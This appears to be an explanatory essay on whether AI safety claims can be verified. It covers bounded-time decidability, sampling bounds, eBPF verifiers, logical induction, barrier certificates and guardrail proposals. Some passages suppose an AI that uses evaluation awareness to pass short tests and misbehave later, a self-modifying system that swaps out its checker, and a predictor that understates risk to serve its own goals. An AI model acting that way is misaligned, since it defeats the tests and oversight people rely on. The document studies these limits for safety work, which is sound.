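Pérez-Acle proves that any of the gatekeeper's rules becomes decidable if it covers only the first T steps of a program's run. The method is to run the program for T steps and check whether it breaks the rule. The duty to answer requests also needs a limit on the number of requests, since otherwise there would be infinitely many to try. For a ten-minute period, T is large but finite, at 1.8 trillion steps on a processor that performs three billion steps a second.

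A cleverer gatekeeper might hope to reach the verdict sooner by studying the code. Pérez-Acle shows that no gatekeeper who is always right can do much better than running the program. The proof uses a program that consults the gatekeeper's own method, here called the checker, and does the opposite of what it predicts:

1. The program obtains a copy of its own code, which is possible in any general-purpose programming language.
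2. It runs the checker on that code, with the time limit T, and does nothing visible in the meantime.
3. If the verdict is "permitted", it performs the forbidden act. If the verdict is "forbidden", it stops without doing anything.

Any verdict that arrives with time to spare is wrong, because the program breaks the rule before the deadline if the verdict is "permitted" and never breaks it if the verdict is "forbidden". A checker that is always right must therefore take so long that the program has almost no time left to act on the verdict. A checker that runs the program for all T steps is slow enough. The program reaches the deadline before it receives a verdict, so it has done nothing forbidden, and "permitted" is correct.

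This resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem, except that a deadline of T steps makes the check time-consuming rather than impossible. If programs can simulate one another efficiently, the checker needs at least T steps divided by some constant. The troublesome program can also be very short, because only the number T in it grows with the deadline, and writing 1.8 trillion takes 41 bits. A gatekeeper therefore can't avoid the problem by accepting only short programs.

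Pérez-Acle also built these programs and ran them against eight checkers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full period was right every time. The other seven included one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, one that flipped a coin, and one that ran the program for half the period. Each of the seven was wrong at every time limit about the program designed to defeat it. The program designed to defeat the half-period checker waited for the verdict and then broke the rule about three steps later.

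In the worst case, an infallible check takes about as long as running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. A faster check must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer. For instance, it may approve only programs of a simple, recognisable kind.

Real computers also have finite memory, so in principle even claims with no deadline are decidable for them. A program that uses m bits of memory, including its record of which instruction comes next, can be in at most 2^m different states. If it runs for more than 2^m steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so it will never perform an act it has not already performed. But even 100 bits allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states, and a computer that went through a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to go through them all. Pérez-Acle proves that an infallible checker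 for such programs needs at least nearly as much memory as the programs it judges.

### How often programs defeat a short test

These results concern the worst case. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 percent were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden act almost immediately, with the median violation between the second and sixth step at every length.

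Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test still missed 30.2 percent, a 16-step test missed 2.9 percent, and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. A 64-step test missed only two programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical", meaning that programs written to defeat a checker will do so, but other programs rarely will.

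The count leaves out programs whose behaviour Pérez-Acle could not determine, and any very late violations would be among those. The result also depends on program length, since the later violations came from the longer programs. For any fixed test length, someone can write a program that counts down past the end of the test before it acts. A test of 128 steps was enough for programs of up to 24 instructions, but that is little evidence about software with millions of lines.

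It is also unclear which group an AI system belongs to. Developers don't assemble AI systems from random instructions, so the 1.6 percent figure is not an estimate about AI. But the program in the proof defeats a checker by carrying a copy of it and having time to run it. An AI system that could predict how its developers would test it might defeat those tests without a copy, and evaluation awareness is a step toward that ability. Passing a short test would then be weak evidence that the system would stay safe until a distant deadline. A test that covers the whole period leaves the system no later time in that period to misbehave, provided it cannot tell the test from real use.

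### Estimating a probability from simulated runs

When a program flips coins, a deadline also makes its probability of harm computable. An analyst can follow every sequence of flips up to the deadline and add up the probabilities of those that end in harm. But 100 flips have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sequences, so the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical. The analyst can estimate the probability with much less computation by running the program many times with fresh coin flips and counting how often it causes harm.

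Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, contrasts unlimited and limited periods for agents that act in a changing environment. An AI system is corrigible, roughly, if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi proposes a design for corrigible agents, but also considers what happens if attackers overwrite an agent's values. Someone would then have to examine an arbitrary agent and determine whether it has any chance of ever violating corrigibility.

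Nayebi proves that, with no time limit, no general procedure can decide whether an agent will ever misbehave. An agent could run a program and misbehave if the program stops, so predicting its behavior would require solving the halting problem. Proposals for supervising advanced AI, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges, don't remove this obstacle. If the agent can consult the same source of answers as its supervisors, they face a harder version of the halting problem, which that source can't solve.

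Nayebi describes a "decidable island" in which safety can be checked over a limited period. The paper defines an agent as safe if its probability of misbehaving within a chosen number of steps is exactly zero, and states that a randomised algorithm can decide this in polynomial time. In the proof, a verifier simulates the agent repeatedly, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and averages the noisy results. It declares the agent safe if the average is below 1/4.

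This procedure can separate agents that carry no risk from agents whose risk is large, such as one half, but it does not establish zero risk. An agent with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would average about 0.1, so with enough runs it would almost certainly pass. A lower threshold would catch smaller risks but require more runs. A verifier needs about 4.6 million runs for a 99 percent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once. An agent that flips 100 coins and causes harm only if they all land heads would pass any test with a feasible number of runs.

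Whether an agent's risk within a deadline is exactly zero can be decided, but no known method is fast in every case, and there probably isn't one. An agent could use its coin flips to guess the solution to a logic puzzle, check the guess, and cause harm only if the guess is right. Its risk is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so a fast test for zero risk would also be a fast test for whether such puzzles have solutions. Most computer scientists believe that no such test exists.

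A claim of 95 percent safety doesn't require zero risk, however, and sampling is well suited to limits of that size. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a sufficient number of independent runs:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in the estimated probability, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of a larger error. For an error of at most 0.01 with 99 percent confidence, both are 0.01, and the formula gives 26,492 runs. If 1,000 of those runs ended in harm, the estimate would be about 3.8 percent. The analyst could then say, with 99 percent confidence, that the true probability in the simulated conditions is at most 4.8 percent, within the 5 percent the claim allows.

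The number of runs the formula requires does not depend on the program's size, its complexity or how well anyone understands it. A system with a trillion parameters needs no more runs than a ten-line program, although each run takes far more computation. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent brings the total to only about 38,000 runs, while halving the error to 0.005 at the original confidence takes about 106,000, four times the original number.

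Landry's argument implies that the claims would fail in the opposite order. Sampling can't establish certainty and is hopeless for showing that a risk is extremely small, but it can easily establish weak bounds.

### Ten percent over ten minutes

Landry's weakest example, read as a safety claim, allows a 90 percent chance of harm within ten minutes. An analyst could assert that bound with 99 percent confidence after two independent simulated runs without harm. If the true chance of harm were above 90 percent, each run would have less than a 10 percent chance of ending without harm, so both would do so less than 1 percent of the time.

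So if someone can run a program and simulate its surroundings, Rice's theorem does not rule out asserting 10 percent alignment over ten minutes. The analyst doesn't need to understand how the system works or predict its behaviour from its code. Landry's example of the alien message assumes that finding out what a program does means running it and accepting the consequences. But the analyst can first run a copy in a sealed simulation, so that any harm happens there.

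Ten years is harder to simulate because the period is more than 500,000 times as long. An analyst with enough computers can do all 26,492 runs at once, but the steps within each run have to happen in order. A simulation that ran at the system's own speed would finish as the ten years ended, too late to support a claim about them. One that ran a thousand times faster would finish in under four days. That may be possible for a slow system that spends most of the day waiting for people to reply, but not for one that already keeps the fastest available hardware busy. Pérez-Acle's theorem means that no infallible general method can skip most of the work.

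Other kinds of prediction can also require too much computation. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, ask whether anyone can predict how many mistakes a language model will make when it responds to a request that its developers have restricted. They treat the model as a learner that builds its response one token, or fragment of text, at a time, and they count departures from the safest response it could give. Littlestone's dimension measures how many mistakes the best possible learner may make in the worst case. Manurangsi and Rubinstein had already shown that no algorithm can approximate this number to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the safety of a response can be unpredictable until the model has produced it and someone has inspected it. They consider this partly an advantage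 because attackers face the same difficulty.

Their result relies on the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, an unproved assumption which implies that certain logic puzzles take exponential time even for algorithms that flip coins. It also assumes that people can influence the model only through prompts and don't have full access to the safe responses. In a small demonstration, Spelda and Stritecky gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a question and a research paper that contained the preferred answer, then correctly predicted how the response would begin. The obstacle to finding the worst-case number of mistakes in advance is the amount of computation, not undecidability. People can still run a model on thousands of sample requests and count the unsafe responses.

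The simulation also has to match the real surroundings. Nayebi's verifier starts with a complete description of the environment, and Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper is told exactly what tools and inputs a program will have. That is realistic for a program that plays chess against itself for ten minutes, but much less so for an agent that reads email and browses the web, because other people decide what it will encounter. Knowing a system's inputs was the first of Landry's five abilities, and the objection has force here even without Rice's theorem. If real users try an attack that no simulated user tries, the estimated risk will be too low, and more runs of the same simulation will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

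## Whether a theorem about all programs binds one system

Developers need to judge only the program they plan to release, not every possible program. The most common reply to arguments from Rice's theorem is therefore that the theorem rules out a method that works for all programs but doesn't settle what anyone can establish about a particular one. The main statement of this reply is *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), in which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge answered Alfonseca and colleagues' containment argument.

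### One program and every program

CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Rice's theorem covers this program too, yet anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have even proved that a particular operating system does what its designers specified.

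This reply is logically correct, because a class with only one question is always decidable. For any given AI system, either the algorithm that always outputs "safe" or the one that always outputs "unsafe" gives the right answer. Undecidability is therefore not the obstacle to judging a single system, but finding out which algorithm is right still requires a proof or some other evidence.

Alfonseca and colleagues tried to apply the theorem to a single system by assuming that a superintelligence might run any program at all, so that judging it would mean judging every program. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any computation, but people choose their computations for reasons, and nobody concludes from this that humans are unpredictable in principle.

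Many AI agents now routinely write and run code, which has made the design advice harder to follow. But if an agent runs a user's potentially endless search for a counterexample and finds one, this harms nobody unless something connects the result to a harmful act.

CSER concedes that AI systems may be too complicated to predict in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk. Its argument rebuts a supposed proof of impossibility but does not show that any system is safe.

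### What training produces

A supporter of Landry can answer that developers don't begin with a particular program. They train a network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, producing a program nobody wrote. They then need a test that works on whatever training produces, which sounds much like a test for arbitrary programs.

The networks that a given training method can produce are a tiny part of all programs. If a network has a fixed size and its numbers have finite precision, there are only finitely many possible networks, so a complete table of correct safety verdicts exists. Pérez-Acle explains that the existence of such a table doesn't give anyone a way to fill it in. A correct table exists for all programs up to any given length, but no algorithm can produce the correct table for every length.

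The test also doesn't have to classify every network as safe or unsafe. It can return "don't know", and a developer who releases only systems that pass needs to be sure only that no unsafe system passes. Critics could still object that in practice no useful system would pass, but Rice's theorem neither proves that nor rules it out.

### Safe programs without a proof

A more serious difficulty is that a particular program can be safe even though a given formal theory (a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them) cannot prove that it is. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent theory includes basic arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms, the theory can neither prove nor refute some statements.

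The halting problem also limits what can be proved about individual programs. Suppose a theory that proves only truths could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. Someone could then run any program while searching through all the theory's proofs. Eventually either the program would stop or a proof that it never stops would turn up. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so for every such theory there is at least one program that runs forever without the theory being able to prove it.

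Mathematicians can write such programs down. *Curious properties of free hypergraph C\*-algebras* (2018) describes a machine that lists everything that follows from a theory's axioms and stops if it finds a contradiction. Suppose the theory is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can serve as a foundation for most of mathematics. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever. But ZFC can't prove that the machine runs forever, because no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, as Gödel also showed. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016) presents a machine with 7,910 states for which ZFC can prove neither that it halts nor that it doesn't, assuming that a stronger set theory is consistent. Making the machine perform a harmful act when it halts would produce a single program that ZFC could not prove safe.

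The program that does harm only if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture may be safe even though ZFC cannot prove it. If the conjecture is false, a finite calculation will reveal the counterexample, so the program is provably unsafe. If the conjecture is true and ZFC can prove it, the proof certifies the program. If it is true and ZFC cannot prove it, the program is safe but has no certificate in ZFC. A proof that ZFC cannot settle the conjecture would show that the program is safe, because ZFC could confirm any counterexample by simple arithmetic. Incompleteness therefore leaves some safe programs of this sort without a certificate, but every unsafe one can be proved unsafe.

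Pérez-Acle shows how to construct, for any rulebook, a safe program that the rulebook won't approve. A rulebook is a method that approves programs only on evidence a machine can check. The program searches for evidence of its own safety that the rulebook would accept, and performs a forbidden act if it finds any. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can't approve this one, so the search never succeeds and the program never performs the act. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple rulebooks. None of the rulebooks approved the program built for it, and none of the programs performed the forbidden act in 100,000 steps. Each program was only about 940 characters longer than its rulebook. Anyone who trusts the rulebook can work out that the program is safe, even though the rulebook can't certify it.

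None of this matters much for a claim with a deadline, because a complete record of the system's run until the deadline is a proof, though it may be extremely long. There is also no obvious reason why the safety of a trained system should depend on a question like the consistency of set theory. CSER observes that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. If a developer has no proof of safety, the more likely reason is that they lack an exact statement of what to prove, or the computing power to prove it.

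### Building only systems that stop

Developers can avoid the hard cases by building only systems that can be checked. Melo and colleagues propose starting from a few components proven to be aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. They also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps.

A standard neural network already meets this requirement, but checking its response to every possible input would take far too long. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs instead. A "judge" function inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a default output it accepts, so the system's outputs always satisfy the judge. The default outputs may make the system less useful, and the guarantee is only as good as the judge. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a function that captures human values and preferences, but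 writing that function is a large part of the alignment problem.

Developers limit the length of a language model's output so that each call finishes. This doesn't guarantee that an agent using the model will finish, because the agent calls the model repeatedly and this outer loop may run forever. A judge that inspects one output at a time may also miss harm caused by many individually acceptable outputs together.

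Melo and colleagues make sure that the agent stops by adding a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest a limit of, for example, 2⁸⁰ steps, and about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to reach that limit.

If the system cannot run indefinitely, the question of whether it is aligned becomes decidable. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the system may still turn out to be misaligned, and that finding out may take too much computation. The restriction adds little to a ten-year safety claim, because the deadline already makes the question decidable.

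### Refusing some safe programs

Pérez-Acle's solution avoids classifying every program. A gatekeeper must admit some programs, such as those its users need, and refuse unsafe ones. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no unsafe ones. Safe programs that nobody needs can be on the list or left off.

For instance, suppose users need only programs with two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. A gatekeeper can recognise these programs by their form and admit them without error. If users needed every safe program, the gatekeeper would have to tell all safe programs from unsafe ones, which the theorems rule out.

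How many safe programs a list excludes depends on how crude the list is. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine with three, four or five states in a simple model. A list limited to machines with no forbidden operation anywhere included 71.9 percent of the safe three-state machines, but only 47.3 percent of the safe five-state ones. In a collection of 483,641 very short programs, more careful methods determined whether 98.2 percent were safe, with no mistakes.

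The Linux operating system, which runs on many of the world's servers, has used such a gatekeeper for years. It lets users load small extensions, called eBPF programs, into its kernel, the core that controls the whole machine. *Keel* (2026) explains that a verifier first checks that each program uses memory safely, has bounded control flow and stops on every input. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) says that the verifier follows every path through the program, one instruction at a time, and tries to prove that each value is used safely. If it can't prove this, it rejects the program.

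The verifier rejects some safe programs because it reasons with approximations. It may record that two numbers each lie between 0 and 10 but not that they are always equal, and so treat their difference as unknown when it is always zero. It may also reject a program because of code that can never run. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes five safe programs that the standard verifier rejected for this reason. An improved version accepted all five and matched the standard verifier's results on 5,563 existing test cases.

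Programmers have to work around these refusals. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects made to safe programs after the verifier rejected them. In 27 cases, they had to break up a large program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, a system that speeds up data retrieval, had to split their code into seven programs.

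Programmers can get the kernel to accept some of the safe programs it rejects by supplying proofs. *Keel* reports that two projects got thousands of these programs accepted by attaching proofs of facts that the verifier couldn't derive. The kernel only has to check each proof, which is much easier than finding one. Better proof methods can keep shrinking the set of rejected safe programs, but Pérez-Acle's construction shows that they can never eliminate it if program length and running time are unlimited.

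eBPF shows that people can run a useful gatekeeper for an undecidable property, but it is a favourable case. The verifier checks a few exactly defined properties of small programs, and a programmer whose code fails can rewrite it until it passes. Alignment has no comparable definition, and developers can't rewrite a trained network line by line.

### Systems that change themselves

The theorem in Gumbau Mezquita's paper states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether a rewrite preserves its safety status. The paper also draws two broader conclusions that do not follow from the theorem. The first is that no algorithm can predict whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. The second is that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute.

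In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer to every input, and the rewrite removes every answer except the one to input 0. Any program known to be safe is certain to be unsafe after the rewrite, so predicting the result is trivial. The theorem still applies because no algorithm can determine which programs are safe before the rewrite.

For some other rewrites, prediction is impossible in general. Suppose a program is safe if it answers its first request correctly, and the rewrite makes it handle the first request as it used to handle the second. We can't infer how the program would answer the second request from the fact that it is safe now, and no algorithm can determine this for every program.

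A simple example also contradicts the claim that only an unchanging system can have lasting certification. Suppose a program returns a number, every number except 3 is safe, and each rewrite adds 1 to the result. This satisfies the theorem's assumptions, since a program that returns 2 becomes unsafe after one rewrite. But a program that returns 4 can be proved safe forever, even though every rewrite changes it, because its result only increases and so never equals 3.

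The theorem does not apply to a system that must prove each change safe before making it. If the first version is safe, and a reliable checker accepts a new version only with a valid proof, every later version is safe too. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies if a system may make only certain changes, but points out that the system gives up some of its capacity to improve. Requiring proofs would also block safe changes whose proofs are too long, just as the eBPF verifier rejects some safe programs.

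The system must also wait for the checker's result and must not change the checker. If it could replace the checker, it would have to show that the new one was reliable, but Gödel's result prevents a theory from proving even its own consistency. Keeping the checker fixed avoids this problem, but the system can never adopt stronger methods of proof.

The theorem doesn't apply to review by people or by tests either, because such review isn't meant to be infallible or to work for every program. Safety then depends on how often reviewers make mistakes. Suppose developers approve one change a week, or 520 in ten years, and each carries the same chance of leading to harm before the next. The ten-year claim of 95 percent safety requires that chance to be no more than about one in 10,000. If it were one in 1,000, the system would have only about a 59 percent chance of getting through all 520 changes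 without harm. Frequent small changes therefore require very reliable review.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

Undecidability doesn't forbid degrees of belief about unproved statements, but standard probability theory has trouble making sense of them.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem using the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might reasonably give this a probability of 10 percent. But if the claim is true, it follows logically from the facts of arithmetic, and probability theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. So probability theory can't represent uncertainty about an unfinished calculation, although it can represent uncertainty about an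 unseen coin toss.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as a slow process produces proofs. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if true and nothing if false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 percent. The prices must prevent any trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably fast from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, a condition called the logical induction criterion. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each once the proof appeared.

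*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that if shares paid out only when a statement was proved, their prices would measure whether the statement is provable rather than whether it is true. Logical induction instead values a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false consistent with what has been proved so far. An unprovable statement can then have a probability above zero, and in the long run the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1.

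Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each statement converges. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The price of a provable statement approaches $1, and the price of a refutable one approaches $0.

The market's prices can also reflect a pattern long before the individual cases are proved. Suppose a simple recipe generates one new program a day, and each program is safe until its own deadline, but confirming this takes an ever longer run. On day n, the market has a price for the statement that the nth program is safe until its deadline. That price approaches $1 as n grows, however far the confirmations fall behind. The market's probabilities are also calibrated in the long run. If it keeps assigning probabilities of about 80 percent, then about 80 percent of those statements are true, provided that the proportion converges.

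These guarantees are weaker for a claim that a program is safe forever. If the theory can neither prove nor refute the claim, its price settles strictly between $0 and $1, even if the program is safe at every step anyone checks. Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can both be logically consistent in the limit and become certain of every general statement whose instances are all true.

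For a claim about the next ten years, the more important weakness is that Garrabrant and colleagues' guarantees set no limit on how long the market may take to learn a pattern. They also call their algorithm impractical. Calibration can look terrible at a given time, too. They imagine batches of statements, each ten times as large as the last, where a single digit of π that nobody can predict makes every statement in a batch true or every one false. A probability of 50 percent is reasonable for each statement, yet a billion in a row may turn out to be true.

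They also prove that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a market meets the criterion. An algorithm could assign 100 percent to every safety claim for ten years, begin to assign sensible probabilities only in the eleventh, and still have all these long-run properties.

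## The view that a bound can be derived from a model

A ten-year claim needs a number that is right from the first day, so guarantees that hold only in the long run are little help. Engineers usually calculate such a number. For example, they describe a bridge and its loads in equations and work out how likely it is to fall. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, and call their programme guaranteed safe AI. They argue that tests alone can't give enough assurance about dangerous systems. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, and users still found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

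### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The programme has three components. The world model predicts how a given output from the AI would affect the world. The safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or poisons. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The AI may accept a sequence only if the calculated risk is below a cautious limit.

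The guarantee is that, if the world behaves as the model describes, the harm defined in the specification has at most the stated probability. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it. This avoids Landry's objection that people have no good model of an AI's inner workings, since they need only a model of its outputs' effects. Such a model may be much simpler than the AI, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a strategy for playing it well.

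Writing the specification can also be hard. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone may depend on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could choose a substitute that is easier to define and measure, but a capable AI may find outputs that satisfy the substitute and still do harm. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

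Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models range from a learned simulator that nobody can interpret, through causal models that experts have fully audited, to models with a proof that they follow from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier grades count as strong, and even the lowest of those three requires a number for how much remains unchecked.

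### How a barrier certificate works

One kind of verifier looks for a barrier certificate, a function that gives every state of the model a score for how close it is to harm. Like the score that limited the risk of the program with a safety margin of 5 units, this score is never negative and is at least 1 in every harmful state. That program's score never rose on average, but *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani, 2018) lets the score rise by up to c on average at each step. If the score is at most γ in every possible starting state, the chance of reaching a harmful state within T steps is at most γ + cT.

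The reasoning is the same as before. If each run stops when it reaches harm, the average score after T steps is at most γ + cT, and the share of harmful runs can't exceed the average score.

*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces the method to Kushner's 1967 work and to Steinhardt and Tedrake, who adapted it to limited periods in 2012. *Formal Synthesis of Stochastic Systems via Control Barrier Certificates* (2019) points out that if c is zero, the bound holds with no time limit. But Jagtap and colleagues explain that a certificate without a time limit requires random disturbances to die away once the system settles. In most real machines the disturbances never stop, so c is above zero and the bound grows with time.

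Suppose the starting score is 0.01, each step is a day, and c is 0.00001. Over 3,650 days the bound is

0.01 + 0.00001 × 3,650 = 0.0465,

or 4.65 percent. Within the model, this proves a claim of 95 percent safety over ten years. The bound passes 5 percent after 4,000 days, or about 11 years, and after 271 years it reaches 100 percent and is useless. It is also sensitive to c. If c were twice as large, the ten-year bound would be 8.3 percent. In a model whose steps last a second instead of a day, c would have to be about 1.2 in 10 billion to give the same 4.65 percent.

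A simple controller produces these numbers. Suppose it keeps a chemical tank near a target temperature, and harm occurs if the tank is ever 10 degrees too hot or too cold. Each day the controller removes a tenth of the current error, and then a random disturbance shifts the temperature up or down. The disturbances average zero, each is independent of the past, and the average of their squares is 0.001. Let the score be the square of the error, divided by 100. If the tank starts 1 degree off target, the score starts at 0.01, and it reaches 1 at an error of 10 degrees. Each day the controller multiplies the score by 0.81 and the disturbance adds 0.00001 on average, so the score's average daily rise is never more than 0.00001.

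The 4.65 percent bound holds for all disturbances that fit this description. If they follow a bell curve, nearly all are smaller than a tenth of a degree, and the chance of a 10-degree error within ten years is practically zero. The average square is also 0.001 if nothing disturbs the tank on most days but its temperature jumps by just over 10 degrees about once in 100,000 days. The chance of harm within ten years is then about 3.6 percent. The bound is far too high in the first case because it also has to cover the second.

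The certificate doesn't cover disturbances that break the model's assumptions. If a faulty valve warmed the tank by 1.1 degrees every day, the error would pass 10 degrees in about three weeks, even though the certificate would still be a correct proof about the model.

### Certificates for buildings and robots

Jagtap and colleagues note that finding a certificate is hard in general. They make the search manageable by considering only polynomial scores, for systems whose behaviour also follows polynomial equations. In one test they modelled the temperatures of ten connected rooms and asked how likely it was that all ten would move from a cool range to a warm one, or the reverse, within a few hours at most. Software took 18 minutes to find two certificates, which together put the chance at no more than 1.8 percent. They also simulated the building 50,000 times and estimated the chance at between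 0.03 and 0.16 percent. This range is much narrower, but there is a one in 100,000 chance that the true value lies outside it.

Jagtap and colleagues need to know how likely each size of disturbance is. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, need only a sample of recorded disturbances. Because the sample might be unrepresentative, their guarantee comes with a confidence level as well as a probability of safety. They still assume that the system's response to each disturbance is known exactly, and also that the disturbances are independent and their distribution never changes.

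In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025) use a related function to choose a controller's actions so that the system stays safe for a set number of steps with a chosen probability. They tried the method in simulation and on a four-legged robot.

An AI agent that reads email and runs code is much harder to describe. The model's state would have to include the agent's memory, the computers it can reach and the people who respond to it. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the plan for a British research programme on such methods, proposes training a neural network to find a suitable score and using a small trusted program to check that the score meets the conditions. Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one, so this may extend the method to systems too complicated for people to certify by hand, although someone must still supply the model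 of the system.

The *Singapore Consensus*, a 2025 report by AI scientists, concluded that methods of this kind could not yet give strong assurance about frontier systems, the most capable AI systems of the time. The newer results on unknown disturbances and robots don't change that conclusion, because they concern systems with known equations of motion.

### A cautious probability over many theories

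A barrier certificate is a proof about a given world model. If several models fit the evidence and disagree about the danger, the analyst has to choose one or allow for them all. In 2024, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed a method that allows for them all by relying on the most pessimistic plausible model. A guardrail would use this method to check each action before an AI takes it, and would block the action if the predicted risk was too high.

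The guardrail needs a rule for when it can ignore a theory. Suppose there are 1,000 theories, one of which is true, and each starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000. As data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the theories that predicted the data best. The true theory may lose weight through bad luck, but the chance that its weight ever falls below a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 percent. The guardrail can therefore ignore any theory whose weight is below 1 in 100,000, and use the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. With at least 99 percent probability, this figure is never lower than the risk under the true theory, however long the guardrail runs.

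This result has the advantage over a barrier certificate that nobody has to know which theory is right. But the true theory must be on the list, and exact Bayesian reasoning over a large set of theories takes too much computation. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss neural networks that approximate this reasoning and should get closer to the exact answer with more size or training time, but a guardrail has to use the approximation available when it acts.

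A cautious guardrail can also block too much. Suppose the risk of an action is 1 percent under nine plausible theories and 30 percent under a tenth. The guardrail must use 30 percent even if the tenth theory has very little weight. With enough strange theories on the list, it might block almost every action.

The guardrail assesses one action at a time, so supporting a ten-year claim requires adding up the risks of all the actions. If each action is allowed a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, then 50 actions can use up the 5 percent that the claim allows. A system that takes a million actions a day would be allowed only a tiny risk per action, and it would be hard to exclude every plausible theory that predicts a higher risk.

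### The chance of training a dangerous predictor

An AI would have to make these predictions, and it might underestimate the risk of actions that served a goal of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound the chance that training produces an AI that does this. They propose a "Scientist AI", which would predict what people and other agents do without having goals itself.

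The training data would distinguish facts from claims. If a website says that a drug is safe, the system learns that the website made this claim, and has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will make the system explain what people say instead of imitating them. The data would also stay fixed during training, and developers would never reward the system for what happened after someone used its predictions. Training would therefore not reward the system for influencing the world, so it would be less likely to learn how to do so.

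A guardrail would use the finished predictor to compare the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it stays silent, and would withhold answers that raise the odds too much. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set threshold even with this guardrail in place. They prove that, at any point in training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

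The definition of R groups all possible predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their predictions are from the ideal ones. Within each group, some fraction of the predictors that random initialisation could produce are dangerous. R is the largest such fraction. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction of a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

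The bound depends on separate arguments that C and R are small, because the theorem doesn't supply their values. For R, Bengio and colleagues consider only harms that require many coordinated errors, or a few very large ones. To help a harmful plan succeed, the predictor would have to underestimate the danger at every step and keep its answers consistent. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and a random predictor has a 1 in 10 chance of making the necessary error at each. If the errors are independent, the chance of making all 20 is 1 in 10²⁰.

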